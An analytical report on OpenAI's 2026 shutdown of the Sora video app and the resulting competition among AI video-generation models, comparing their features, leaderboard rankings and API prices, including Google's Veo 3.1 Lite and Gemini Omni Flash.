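The most detailed account is *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on March 29. It reports that OpenAI was weeks from finishing a model code-named Spud and needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. Some OpenAI researchers could see on an internal dashboard how many chips each team had, and they were surprised at Sora's share because video earned little and did nothing to improve the company's language models. The Sora team was about to start training another video model, for use inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI cancelled it after working out the cost.

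Heath (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, reported much the same after spending part of a day at OpenAI's headquarters. He described staff under "tremendous pressure" to catch up with rival AI company Anthropic in coding products. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo had said on a podcast that Sora was "really nailing creation" and hinted at bringing video to ChatGPT, so either the decision to close Sora was recent or she didn't know it was coming.

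OpenAI's statements and two separate reports therefore support the chip explanation. However, the reporters may have relied on some of the same people, and a chip shortage is a more flattering reason to close a product than too few users.

Sora was short of users. Jin and Toonkel cite Similarweb's traffic estimates, which show the app peaking at about a million users worldwide soon after launch and then falling below 500,000. Appfigures, which tracks app downloads, estimated that new downloads fell by 32% from November to December, normally a good month for apps. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* puts the fall in downloads from November to February at about 66% and the app's lifetime revenue at $1.4 million to $2.1 million. Even the higher figure is only about $12,000 a day from launch to the closure announcement. The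 revenue figures probably exclude ChatGPT subscriptions, the main way people paid for Sora, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many subscribers would have left without it.

Sora had also fallen behind other models. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Sora 2 Pro, the more advanced version, ranked 19th on Artificial Analysis' text-to-video leaderboard, behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. The leaderboard can include several versions from one company, so fewer than 18 companies may have been ahead of OpenAI. The ranking helps to explain why OpenAI would hesitate to pay for another round of training, though no one at the company has publicly given it as a reason.

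The last pressure was a planned initial public offering (IPO). Jin and Toonkel describe executives looking harder at Sora's costs as the IPO approached, and TheWrap, citing the Journal, said it could come as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed draft paperwork in June but had not decided on timing and warned that "it may be a while". The filing makes the Journal's account more credible, although it came 11 weeks after the closure and doesn't show what executives were thinking in March.

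OpenAI may revive Sora. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, published later in 2026, describes the closure as part of cuts to "side projects" that used a lot of server capacity. A revival would best fit the chip shortage explanation, since a shortage can end, while bored users are harder to win back.

### From $1 million to $15 million a day

Estimates of Sora's running costs differ by a factor of 15 or more, mainly because they cover different months and use different kinds of evidence.

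Forbes published the highest estimate of Sora's running costs in autumn 2025, while OpenAI still restricted the app to early users. One input, according to Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*, came from Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, who told Forbes that a ten-second clip could cost OpenAI roughly $1.30. Forbes put the total at about $15 million a day, or more than $5 billion a year. Futurism warned that the estimate depended on "several moving targets", including chip prices, the model's efficiency, and the number of users and videos.

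The figure of $1 million a day comes from Jin and Toonkel, who attribute it to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. That person said Sora was "losing" the money, and the article doesn't say whether the loss included salaries or the training of new models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* repeated the figure as a cost rather than a loss. Because the app brought in so little revenue, the cost and the loss would be nearly equal unless OpenAI credited Sora with part of its subscription income.

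A third figure, hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, has circulated without a named source or a calculation, so its assumptions cannot be checked.

Mathivanan's cost per clip can be used to test all three against the number of users. The last row uses $300,000 as an example of "hundreds of thousands".

| Cost per day | Clips per day at $1.30 each | Clips per user, with 1 million users | Clips per user, with 500,000 users |
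|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | 11.5 million | 11.5 | 23 |
| $1 million | 769,000 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| $300,000 | 231,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If the user counts are daily, as DeepLearning.AI describes them, $15 million a day would have required every user at the app's peak to make 11 or 12 clips a day. Some may have done that in the first rush. By March, the app had half as many users, and each would have had to make 23, while DeepLearning.AI puts the free allowance at about five. The $1 million figure requires only one or two clips per user, which is plausible for an app where many people mostly watch. It is the best of the three figures for early 2026, but only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

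When Sora closed, Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) nevertheless repeated the Forbes estimate as a current figure. It reported Forbes as estimating that OpenAI "spends" $15 million a day, alongside an executive's remark that this was "completely unsustainable". Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, had made that remark about the app's economics on October 30, 2025. He confirmed that OpenAI was losing money on the app at that time but didn't say how much.

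At $1 million a day, Sora would have lost about $365 million a year. OpenAI could have covered that loss, since it was then completing a funding round of more than $120 billion. Buying more chips at short notice would have been harder, which is another reason to take Altman's explanation seriously.

### A free app and a metered API

Each clip made in a free video app adds to the company's costs but not to its revenue. A social network spends almost nothing to store and show a text post, but each Sora clip took minutes of computing to generate. At $1.30 a clip, a user who made five free clips a day for a month would have cost OpenAI $195. A $20 subscription would cover about 15 clips at that rate.

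An API that charges by the second brings in money with every clip, and the developer decides whether each clip is worth making. If the developer's users lose interest, Google loses sales but doesn't pay to generate clips that nobody bought.

At the rate Mathivanan estimated for Sora, an eight-second clip would cost $1.04 to generate. Google charges 40 cents for one on Lite and 80 cents on Fast at 720p, so if its costs were the same, it would lose money on both despite charging by the second. It would make money on Standard, at $3.20. Google has not published its costs, but they could easily be lower, because it designs its own chips and may have built Lite to need much less computing power than Sora 2.

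PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) took the opposite view two days after the closure. It argued that if OpenAI was spending $15 million a day, Google was "likely spending something similar" on Veo, and doubted that Google earned nearly as much back. The $15 million is the out-of-date Forbes figure, and the comparison assumes that Google had a similar number of free users. The doubt about revenue is more reasonable for Google's consumer products, such as YouTube Shorts, than for an API with no free tier.

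OpenAI also closed its paid Sora API, which losses on free clips can't explain. When chips are scarce, a product has to earn more per chip than the alternatives, and an OpenAI spokeswoman told Jin and Toonkel that the company was directing computing to where it "drives the most long-term economic value". Paid video could have covered its costs and still earned less per chip than coding tools. Google faced the same trade-off, and a model that needs less computing per clip would be one way to stay in video while using fewer chips.

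### The Disney deal

The closure also ended an agreement with Disney that had made Sora look secure. Under the agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced on December 11, Disney was to license more than 200 characters to Sora for three years, including Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader. The license did not cover actors' faces or voices. Disney+ would show a selection of the clips made with Sora. Disney would also use OpenAI's models in its business, buy $1 billion of OpenAI's shares, and receive warrants to buy more later.

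The $1 billion was an investment by Disney in OpenAI, not a fee for the characters. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal was "entirely in stock warrants rather than a cash licensing fee", so OpenAI would apparently have paid for the characters with rights to buy its own shares.

Disney never made the investment. OpenAI had announced that the whole transaction was subject to final contracts and approval by both boards, and Heath called it a "handshake" deal. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands. According to the Disney Tourist Blog, two people told Reuters the same and said the transaction had never closed. Michael Traube, a lawyer at Hughes Hubbard, thought an investment of that size would take time to arrange. He also said OpenAI might have delayed the paperwork once it expected to close Sora, but offered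 no evidence.

Accounts differ on how Disney learned of the closure. A Reuters source called it "a big rug-pull" and said Disney's team heard 30 minutes after a meeting with OpenAI about Sora. Jin and Toonkel wrote that many Disney executives had less than an hour's notice. Altman said he had warned both Bob Iger, who had just stepped down as Disney's chief executive, and Iger's successor, Josh D'Amaro. He said D'Amaro replied, "I get it". These accounts can all be true if Iger and D'Amaro did not pass the warning on to others at Disney.

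Altman also said that the companies were still looking for something to do together, but Jin and Toonkel described the relationship as "effectively dormant" and wrote that Disney was talking to more than a dozen other possible partners. Google was not an obvious replacement, because the day before Disney announced its agreement with OpenAI, it had sent Google a letter alleging infringement of Disney's copyrights "on a massive scale".

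### Harms that outlasted the app

Sora's early popularity came partly from clips of people who had not agreed to appear in them. Users made videos of living and dead celebrities. Martin Luther King Jr. became a favorite, and people had him announce that his dream was a new season of the video game Fortnite. OpenAI removed his likeness after his estate complained, and also began to require consent for celebrities' faces and voices. MacRumors believes the consent requirement reduced interest in the app (*OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App*, 2026). Film studios and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to Sora's use of copyrighted work and performers' likenesses, and Altman tightened the copyright controls. Some OpenAI employees had worried about safety before the launch.

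Sam Gregory runs Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI. In Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026), an article for The Verge, he said he wasn't sorry to see the app go, but he was angry that companies seem to change course for business reasons and not because of the harm they do. He argued that in six months Sora had "normalized a world" in which people can't be sure what they are seeing, whether it is a joke or footage of a conflict, and that the consequences would outlast the app.

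The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which republished part of the article, summarized this as criticism of a "lack of redress". But Gregory's quoted words are about OpenAI's motives and the damage to public trust, which a payment or apology could not easily repair. A person who appeared in a fake clip without consent has a more practical need for redress. Closing the app stops people from making new clips there, but doesn't remove copies on other sites.

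OpenAI's statement to The Verge about computing and robotics didn't address the harms. Its help page on the closure covers exporting videos, deleting data and refunds for people who made clips, but has no advice for people who appear in the clips. OpenAI also plans to delete the data associated with users' accounts after any final export period. That protects users' privacy, but could make it harder for someone to find out later who made a clip of them.

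OpenAI had taken some safety measures while Sora was open, including the consent rules and, in the guide it published the day before the closure, stricter protections for videos with children and teenagers. Gregory complains that such measures lacked "real money, real investment, real will". The closure doesn't settle whether that is true, because OpenAI has never said that safety played any part in its decision.

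### Was Lite a reply to OpenAI?

Li presented Lite as a commitment to video following "OpenAI's Sora exit". Google's wording encouraged that reading by offering an assurance that few people would have needed a week earlier. The launch post ended with a promise that Google's "commitment to making video generation more available to developers" would continue, and Google staff posted that "video's here to stay".

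Google also had a commercial reason to act quickly. Developers using Sora's API had just learned it would close in September, with no replacement from OpenAI. A cheap new model and a price cut on Fast were well timed to attract them. The eight-day delay in publishing Lite's model card might be a sign of hurry, though companies also publish documents late for other reasons.

The evidence that Google had already planned the release is stronger. Even Disney's team had less than an hour's notice of the closure, so Google probably had no more than a week to respond. Some methods of making a model cheaper need little extra training, but Google also had to test Lite, write its documentation, set up billing and prepare a second release on its enterprise platform, which followed two days later. Lite also fits an existing pattern, since Google had released its low-cost text model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite,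 three weeks before OpenAI's announcement and had cut Veo prices the previous September.

It is harder to tell whether Google planned the price cut on Fast before it learned of Sora's closure. Google gave a week's notice, which suggests the cut was scheduled, but a company can decide on a new price quickly. Google could also have moved the launch forward by a few days or lowered Lite's price after hearing about Sora. Most likely, Google had the model ready and used Sora's closure to promote it.

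Developers who took "here to stay" as a promise about Lite would have been disappointed. A developer who moved from Sora's API to Lite might have had to move again on October 22, four weeks after Sora ended. Google gave just over three weeks' notice, compared with six months from OpenAI.

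## Rival video models in spring 2026

Developers leaving Sora's API in spring 2026 had many other models to choose from, most of them from Chinese companies. The table compares Lite with the main closed models available through an API by the end of April.

| Model | Company | Released | Clip length | Resolution | Sound | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Lite | Google | March 31, 2026 | 4, 6 or 8 s | 720p, 1080p | Yes | Text, images |
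| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | February 12, 2026 | 4–15 s | 480p, 720p | Yes, stereo | Text, images, video, audio |
| Kling 3.0 | Kuaishou | February 5, 2026 | 3–15 s | 720p, 1080p, and 4K by May | Yes | Text, images, video |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | Alibaba | April 27, 2026 | 3–15 s | 720p, 1080p | Yes | Text, images, video |
| Grok Imagine | xAI | January 2026 | 1–15 s | 480p, 720p | Yes | Text, images, video |
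| Gen-4.5 | Runway | December 2025 | 2–10 s | 720p | No | Text, images |

Lite had the shortest maximum length. Most of the others could also work from existing footage, which Lite doesn't accept.

Seedance 2.0 comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, although The Decoder credited it to Alibaba in its launch report on Lite. Its main attraction was how much reference material it could use. According to ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), one request can include nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. A director could take a character from a photograph, a camera movement from one clip and a voice from another. Seedance can also cut between several shots in one clip. ByteDance acknowledged that the model occasionally distorts audio and has trouble with fine detail, written text and scenes with several subjects.

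Kuaishou, a Beijing video company, sells two versions of Kling 3.0, both of which can make up to six camera cuts in a clip. The Omni version can also copy a person's appearance and voice from a three-to-eight-second reference video, and have each character speak a different language. Kling AI says about 70% of its revenue comes from overseas, and it runs a global API from Singapore, so developers outside China were already its main market.

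HappyHorse 1.0 became well known before most people knew who had made it. *Happy Horse 1.0* (2026), a post on the developer site DEV, reported that it ranked first on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for silent text-to-video on April 8, with its maker listed only as "HappyHorse". Alibaba put the model on its international cloud service on April 27, according to *Alibaba HappyHorse-1.0*, a guide from the website Okmiku. Alibaba also sold the Wan models. The versions in the earlier examples were open, but Artificial Analysis doesn't mark the newer Wan 2.6, released in December 2025, as having open weights.

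Grok Imagine, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was cheap and could edit and extend clips as well as generate them. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, from DeepLearning.AI, reported that the model led Arena's image-to-video leaderboard with 1,400 points, five ahead of Veo 3.1. According to the comparison site rgb.ir, which cited Runway's technical specification, Runway's Gen-4.5 made only silent clips through the API, so developers had to add any dialogue afterwards.

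The latest video model from MiniMax, a Shanghai company, was Hailuo 2.3, released in October 2025. It did not appear on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for video with sound. The highest-rated model there with open weights (parameters that anyone can download) was LTX-2.3 Fast, which Lightricks released in March 2026. Developers could run it on their own hardware, without another company's request limits, or pay Lightricks to run it.

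### Prices in April 2026

Most of these companies charge by the second, but ByteDance charges for Seedance by the token. CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026) gave the price as 46 yuan per million tokens, with a 15-second clip using about 308,880. At the mid-April exchange rate of 6.817 yuan to the dollar, the price per second is:

308,880 ÷ 15 = 20,592 tokens

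20,592 × 46 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.947 yuan

0.947 ÷ 6.817 = $0.139

CnTechPost did not state the resolution, but its token count shows it was close to 720p. *Seedance 2.0 Pricing*, from Segmind, which resells the model, calculates tokens as width × height × frame rate × seconds ÷ 1,024. At 24 frames per second, CnTechPost's figure fits a 1248 × 704 pixel frame. A full 1280 × 720 frame would use 21,600 tokens per second and cost 14.6 cents per second.

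The table gives each company's own API price for 720p video with sound. Sora 2 is there for reference.

| Model | Price per second | Eight-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Lite | $0.05 | $0.40 |
| Grok Imagine | $0.07 | $0.56 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, from April 7 | $0.10 | $0.80 |
| Sora 2 | $0.10 | $0.80 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | $0.112 | $0.90 |
| Kling 3.0 | $0.126 | $1.01 |
| Seedance 2.0, in China | $0.139 | $1.11 |
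| HappyHorse 1.0, from April 27 | $0.14 | $1.12 |
| Veo 3.1 Standard | $0.40 | $3.20 |

Some of these prices come from slightly later lists. Kling AI checked its prices on May 29, and the Sora 2 price is from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard of around June. The Grok Imagine price on xAI's *grok-imagine-video* page is undated, but it matches DeepLearning.AI's earlier figure and that leaderboard. Gen-4.5 is left out because it has no sound. It cost 12 cents per second, according to OpenRouter's *Runway* page, more than twice as much as Lite for a silent clip.

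Lite was the cheapest model in the table, but other models on the market cost less. Artificial Analysis listed LTX-2.3 Fast at $2.40 per minute of 1080p video with sound, or four cents per second, which was half of Lite's 1080p price and below even its 720p price. In May, Sapiens AI's Agnes-Video-V2.0 appeared at half a cent per second. Google had called Lite "our most cost-effective" model, which compared it only with Google's own models.

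Kling's older 2.6 model cost 4.2 cents per second for silent clips in its standard mode. That was cheaper than Lite on the Gemini API but more expensive than Lite on Google's enterprise platform, where silent clips cost three cents per second.

Large customers could pay less than Kling's listed rates by buying in advance. *Video Generation API*, a copy of Kling's price list from before April 30, lists a package of 60,000 units for $6,720, a 20% discount. Unused units expire after 180 days. Omni uses 0.8 units per second at 720p with sound, so the package covers 75,000 seconds at about nine cents each. The same amount of video on Lite would cost $3,750, with no payment in advance.

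### Were any rivals both cheaper and better?

Around June 2026, Lite ranked 12th of 23 models on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for text-to-video with sound, scoring 1,075 points. The models fall into three groups.

Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse 1.0 tied for first place with 1,211 points each, 112 ahead of the next model. Each led Lite by 136 points, so either would be expected to beat it in 69% of comparisons. Both cost about 2.8 times as much as Lite at 720p.

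The next 11 models, from Kling 3.0 Omni at 1080p (1,099 points) down to Sora 2 Pro (1,072), were so close that the highest would beat the lowest only 54% of the time. Lite was in this group, along with Fast, Standard, Sora 2 and Grok Imagine. Price was a poor guide to quality here, since Sora 2 Pro cost $30 per minute and scored three points less than Lite, which cost $4.80.

All the cheaper models except Grok Imagine ranked lower. LTX-2.3 Fast had 976 points, and Lite would be expected to beat it 64% of the time. Agnes-Video-V2.0 came last with 887 points.

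No model on the leaderboard was clearly both cheaper and better than Lite. Only Grok Imagine is listed with a lower price and a higher rating, at $4.20 per minute and 1,078 points. The price column is meant to show 1080p prices, but $4.20 is Grok Imagine's price at 720p, its maximum resolution. Lite cost $3.00 per minute at 720p. Grok Imagine's three-point lead in rating is also well within the margins of error, which are nine or ten points for each model.

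The same column is also unreliable for other models. It lists all four Kling 3.0 versions at exactly twice Kling AI's own prices, and it still showed no API for Seedance, which ByteDance had been selling since April.

HappyHorse led Seedance by 84 points on the leaderboard for silent clips, enough to win about 62% of comparisons, but the two were level on the leaderboard for clips with sound. A shop that wanted silent product animations would have had more reason to choose HappyHorse than a developer making scenes with dialogue would.

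The two leaders could still be worth their price for difficult scenes. By the earlier formula, a usable clip costs less with Lite than with Seedance if the developer's acceptance rate for Lite clips is more than 36% of the rate for Seedance clips. Lite should easily meet that threshold for a slowly turning chair. It might not for the figure skating and sword fights in ByteDance's demonstrations, if Seedance handles them as well as ByteDance's chosen examples suggest.

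### Access, limits and waiting times

ByteDance opened Seedance to developers in stages. It published API prices in early March, when only invited companies could use the model. According to Wallstreetcn's *Seedance 2.0 Officially Opens with 120 Trillion Tokens as a Base* (2026), it began a public test for business customers in China on April 2 and dropped a minimum commitment of about 10 million, presumably yuan. New customers still faced limits on how many clips they could generate at once. ByteDance launched the model fully on April 14, two weeks after Lite's launch, including an API from BytePlus, its cloud business abroad. CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026) described ByteDance as taking advantage of Sora's closure.

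The BytePlus launch covered more than 100 countries but not the United States, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*. CapCut, ByteDance's video editing app, had introduced Seedance in Africa, South America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia in late March, as CnTechPost's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes overseas after Hollywood copyright clash* (2026) reported, and later added paying users in the US, Japan and parts of Europe. But an American company that wanted to build Seedance into its own product would have needed a reseller. One reseller, Higgsfield, charged six times the price of Lite, at 30 cents per second according to DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

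Request limits could matter more than price for a high-volume application. xAI lists a limit of 70 requests per minute for Grok Imagine, and Alibaba Cloud lists 300 for Wan 2.7, a later version of Wan. New customers of Lite reported a limit of ten requests per day. A company testing an idea with a few hundred clips might therefore have chosen Grok Imagine, even though it cost two cents more per second of video.

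Waiting times also varied widely. In early 2026, DeepLearning.AI cited average times from Artificial Analysis: 110 seconds for Grok Imagine, 167 for Hailuo 2.3 and 448 for Sora 2 Pro. The comparison is rough because the clip lengths aren't given. Okmiku's guide lists one to five minutes for HappyHorse, within Google's range for Veo.

Runway's terms place its services under US export control law, according to rgb.ir, so developers in some countries may be unable to use Gen-4.5.

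### The studios' complaints about Seedance

Soon after Seedance's release in China, a generated clip with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt spread online. Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter within days. A person familiar with the letter told Reuters that Disney accused ByteDance of supplying Seedance with "a pirated library" of characters from Star Wars, Marvel and other franchises. Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures also sent letters.

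On February 20 the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, followed with a cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance alleging "pervasive and widespread infringement". It was the MPA's first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The MPA gave ByteDance a week to confirm in writing what it had done about the problem.

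ByteDance responded to Disney's complaint by saying that it respected intellectual property and was "taking steps to strengthen current safeguards" against unauthorized use "by users", as quoted in ARY News' *ByteDance pledges to prevent unauthorised IP use on AI video tool*. But Disney also objected to the material ByteDance had used to train the model, and filtering users' requests doesn't undo that training. A helpdesk of the European Commission (2026) noted that ByteDance hadn't explained what it would change. US senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch dismissed the pledges as "a delay tactic" and told ByteDance to shut Seedance down, according to *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*, from Senator Blackburn's office.

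The measures became clearer when ByteDance sold the model abroad. BytePlus blocked realistic human faces as source material and filtered requests for copyrighted content. Approved customers could use a library of more than 10,000 virtual people, or real people who had given permission. BytePlus also attached C2PA credentials, standard labels that record how a file was made. DeepLearning.AI found it unclear whether the safeguards in CapCut also applied to clips made through other companies' APIs.

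ByteDance and the MPA reached an agreement on August 17 that covers Seedance and ByteDance's image model Seedream, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). Chen (2026), in *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs*, describes it as a memorandum of understanding, which is often not legally binding. Two days later, TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reported new safeguards.

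The dispute delayed Seedance's release abroad, and stricter filters could block prompts that had worked for developers the week before. Choosing another company didn't remove the legal risk. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had sued MiniMax in September 2025, as Bloomberg's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Sue Chinese AI Startup MiniMax* (2025) reported, and Disney had sent Google an infringement letter that December.

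### Newer versions and their prices

Every company in the spring comparison except Runway and OpenAI has since released a newer video model. Many of the latest prices come from Runway's *API Pricing & Costs*, because Runway now sells other companies' models alongside its own. Runway charges one cent per credit, so a model that uses ten credits per second costs ten cents per second.

| Line | Version | Price per second at 720p | Seller and date |
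|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance | 2.5 | $0.231 | BytePlus, 2026 |
| Kling | 4.0 | $0.157 | Runway, from December 1 |
| Kling | 4.0 Flash | $0.094 | Runway, November |
| HappyHorse | 1.1 | $0.14 | Cloudflare, 2026 |
| Wan | 3 | $0.10 | Runway, November |
| Grok Imagine | 1.5 | $0.14 | xAI, 2026 |
| Grok Imagine | 1.5 Lite | $0.03 | Runway, November |
| Runway | Gen-4.5, silent | $0.12 | Runway, November |
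| MiniMax | Hailuo 3, at 768p | $0.10 | Runway, November |

The Seedance figure is from CometAPI, which quotes BytePlus's price of $1.156 for a five-second clip, and the HappyHorse figure is from Cloudflare's *HappyHorse 1.1 T2V* page. Runway's prices can include a markup. For example, it charges 16 cents for Grok Imagine 1.5, while xAI's *grok-imagine-video-1.5* page lists 14 cents. Kling 3.0 Omni still sells at its spring price of 11.2 cents, which CostBench confirmed on November 20 in *All Kling API Plans & Pricing*.

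The price of the main version of Grok Imagine has doubled since the spring, and Seedance's has risen by well over half. xAI and Kuaishou have also added cheaper tiers, much as Google did with Lite. Grok Imagine 1.5 Lite costs three cents per second at 720p, 40% less than Veo 3.1 Lite did, but 14 cents per second at 1080p, compared with eight for Veo 3.1 Lite.

The quality of open models has improved faster than their prices have fallen. Lightricks has moved on to LTX-2.5, and MiniMax released H3 with open weights in July. Around August, H3 ranked second on Artificial Analysis's image-to-video leaderboard with 1,184 points, 116 more than Lite. MiniMax charged 13 cents per second for it. In the spring, the best open model with sound was 99 points behind Lite on the text-to-video leaderboard.

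## Gemini Omni Flash and Lite's place in Google's range

About seven weeks after releasing Lite, Google introduced a different kind of video model, the Gemini Omni family, at its I/O conference in May 2026. Windows Report's *Google's New 'Gemini Omni Flash' Model Can Generate "Anything From Any Input"* (2026) quoted Google's promise that Omni would generate "anything from any input", starting with video.

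Google released the first model, Gemini Omni Flash, to consumers before developers. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, paying subscribers got it that day in the Gemini app and Flow, and YouTube Shorts users got it free starting that week. Google had been using Veo in all three products. Developers got access on June 30.

### Making and editing clips with one model

With Lite, a developer who finds a mistake in a clip has to generate a new one, which may differ in other ways too. Omni Flash also accepts existing footage, and a user can ask for changes in ordinary language. A shop could generate a clip of a red chair, ask for a blue one, and then for evening light, without starting again.

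Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Bringing speed and strong cost performance to the market*, described the edits Google intended, such as swapping a character, relighting a scene or changing the camera angle while keeping the original sound and picture. Google had named no customers for Lite, but this announcement quoted three for Omni Flash: Adobe, the video company Invideo and the advertising group WPP. WPP's teams had tested product swaps, style changes and versions of the same material for different markets. This work requires many variants of one approved clip, and Lite is poorly suited to it because it generates each clip anew.

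Developers could not use "any input", however. Gerstenhaber listed audio references among the features still to come, although Windows Report described a model that combines text, images, audio and video. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview*, the specification for the next version on the enterprise platform, marks audio input as unsupported. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), a software directory page for the version after that, lists only text, images and video as inputs. Omni does generate sound with its clips.

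### From the June preview to 15-second clips

Google has released three versions of Omni Flash for developers.

| Release on the Gemini API | Version | Clip length | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2026 | Omni Flash, in preview | 3–10 seconds | 720p |
| August 27, 2026 | Omni 1.1 Flash | 3–10 seconds | 360p, 720p, 1080p, 4K |
| November 5, 2026 | Omni 1.2 Flash | 3–15 seconds | 360p, 720p, 1080p, 4K |

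The preview lacked several features that Veo 3.1 already offered, including video extension, the option to set a last frame, and resolutions above 720p. Google added all of these in 1.1 Flash, the first version to leave preview on the Gemini API. *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* (Nangia and Fortin, 2026) announced the release to developers. Google produces the 1080p and 4K video by upscaling. The new 360p setting is useful mainly for cheap drafts.

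In September, Google put a lighter model, Omni 1.1 Flash-Lite, into Google Vids, its video editor. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google's Omni video generator is now free to try in Vids* that anyone with a Google account could use it to make 1080p videos for free, and that Google had not mentioned any limits for free users.

The November release, 1.2 Flash, raised the maximum clip length by half. Developers can choose any whole number of seconds from three to 15 (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*), whereas Lite offers only three lengths. Google also promised more natural speech and less drift in how characters and objects look. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Google's entries, adds that the model accepts up to six reference images and that Google doubled the request limits for paying customers.

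The maximum length of a video that developers can build by extension seems to have fallen from 40 seconds with Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 to 30 seconds with 1.2. The 40-second figure comes from *Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 Pricing* by Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models. Google announced on November 5 that it would send all requests for 1.1 to 1.2 from December 3, so a developer whose application made 40-second videos had four weeks to change it.

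### Billing by the token

Google charges for Omni by the token, as ByteDance does for Seedance, so developers have to work out the price per second themselves. These tokens are billing units and may not match the tokens the network processes.

Google counted 5,792 tokens for each second of 720p video from the preview version and charged $17.50 per million. For 1.2 Flash, it cut the rate to $12.00:

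5,792 × 17.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.101

5,792 × 12.00 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.070

The second result is right only if 1.2 Flash still uses 5,792 tokens per second. TrustList, which took its figures from Google's pages, gives the same count and a price of about seven cents. The count also fits 1.1 Flash, whose output limit on Google Cloud is 57,920 tokens, enough for exactly ten seconds.

TrustList also lists an output limit of 65,536 tokens for 1.2 Flash, but a 15-second clip would use 86,880. The limit may not apply to video, or one of the numbers may be out of date. TrustList prices a 15-second clip at about $1.04, which matches the full 86,880 tokens, so seven cents per second is probably correct.

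The rates for Omni at each resolution come from Atlas Cloud for 1.1 and TrustList for 1.2. Lite's are there for comparison.

| Price per second | Omni 1.1 Flash | Omni 1.2 Flash | Veo 3.1 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360p | $0.03 | $0.023 | Not available |
| 720p | $0.10 | $0.07 | $0.05 |
| 1080p | $0.15 | $0.104 | $0.08 |
| 4K | $0.30 | $0.209 | Not available |

A second of 4K video costs three times as much as a second of 720p video, although it has nine times as many pixels. Upscaling may explain why the price rises less than the pixel count, because it doesn't require generating every pixel from noise.

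Omni's input costs $1.50 per million tokens, whereas Veo's is free. A 1,000-token written prompt costs only 0.15 cents. Edits cost more because Google bills for the new video each time. A ten-second clip at 720p costs about 70 cents on 1.2 Flash, so making one and editing it three times would cost about $2.80 plus the input.

### Is Lite still the cheapest?

At 720p, Omni Flash cost twice as much as Lite until November and has cost 39% more since then. An eight-second clip costs 40 cents on Lite and 56 cents on Omni 1.2 Flash.

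The November price cut hurt Fast more than Lite. Omni Flash had launched at Fast's price of ten cents per second for 720p, and 1.2 Flash costs less than Fast at every resolution they share. Price is no longer a reason to choose Fast for extension, reference images or 4K. Lite is the only Veo 3.1 tier still cheaper than Omni at the same resolution.

Even Lite costs more than Omni 1.2 Flash for 1080p clips of up to six seconds, because Lite has an eight-second minimum at that resolution, which costs 64 cents. On Omni 1.2 Flash, a three-second 1080p clip costs about 31 cents and a six-second one about 63 cents. Lite is cheaper from seven seconds upward.

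Omni is also cheaper than Lite for rough drafts. A second of 360p video cost about three cents with 1.1 Flash and costs 2.3 cents with 1.2 Flash, which is less than half of Lite's lowest price on the Gemini API. Ten eight-second drafts at 360p and a final version at 1080p cost $2.69 in total on 1.2 Flash, while ten drafts of the same length on Lite at 720p cost $4.00 without a final version. The final Omni clip may not match the chosen draft exactly, but the prompt should carry over better than it would from Lite to Standard, because the same Omni model makes both the draft and the final clip.

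Editing could also favor Omni when many clips need correcting. Suppose both models get the same share of eight-second 720p clips right, and one edit on Omni always fixes a bad clip. If half of the first attempts are good, the average usable clip costs 83 cents on Omni 1.2 Flash, not counting input, and 80 cents on Lite. If only 30% are good, it costs 95 cents on Omni and $1.33 on Lite. Edits won't always work, and TrustList found no independent test showing how often they do on 1.2 Flash.

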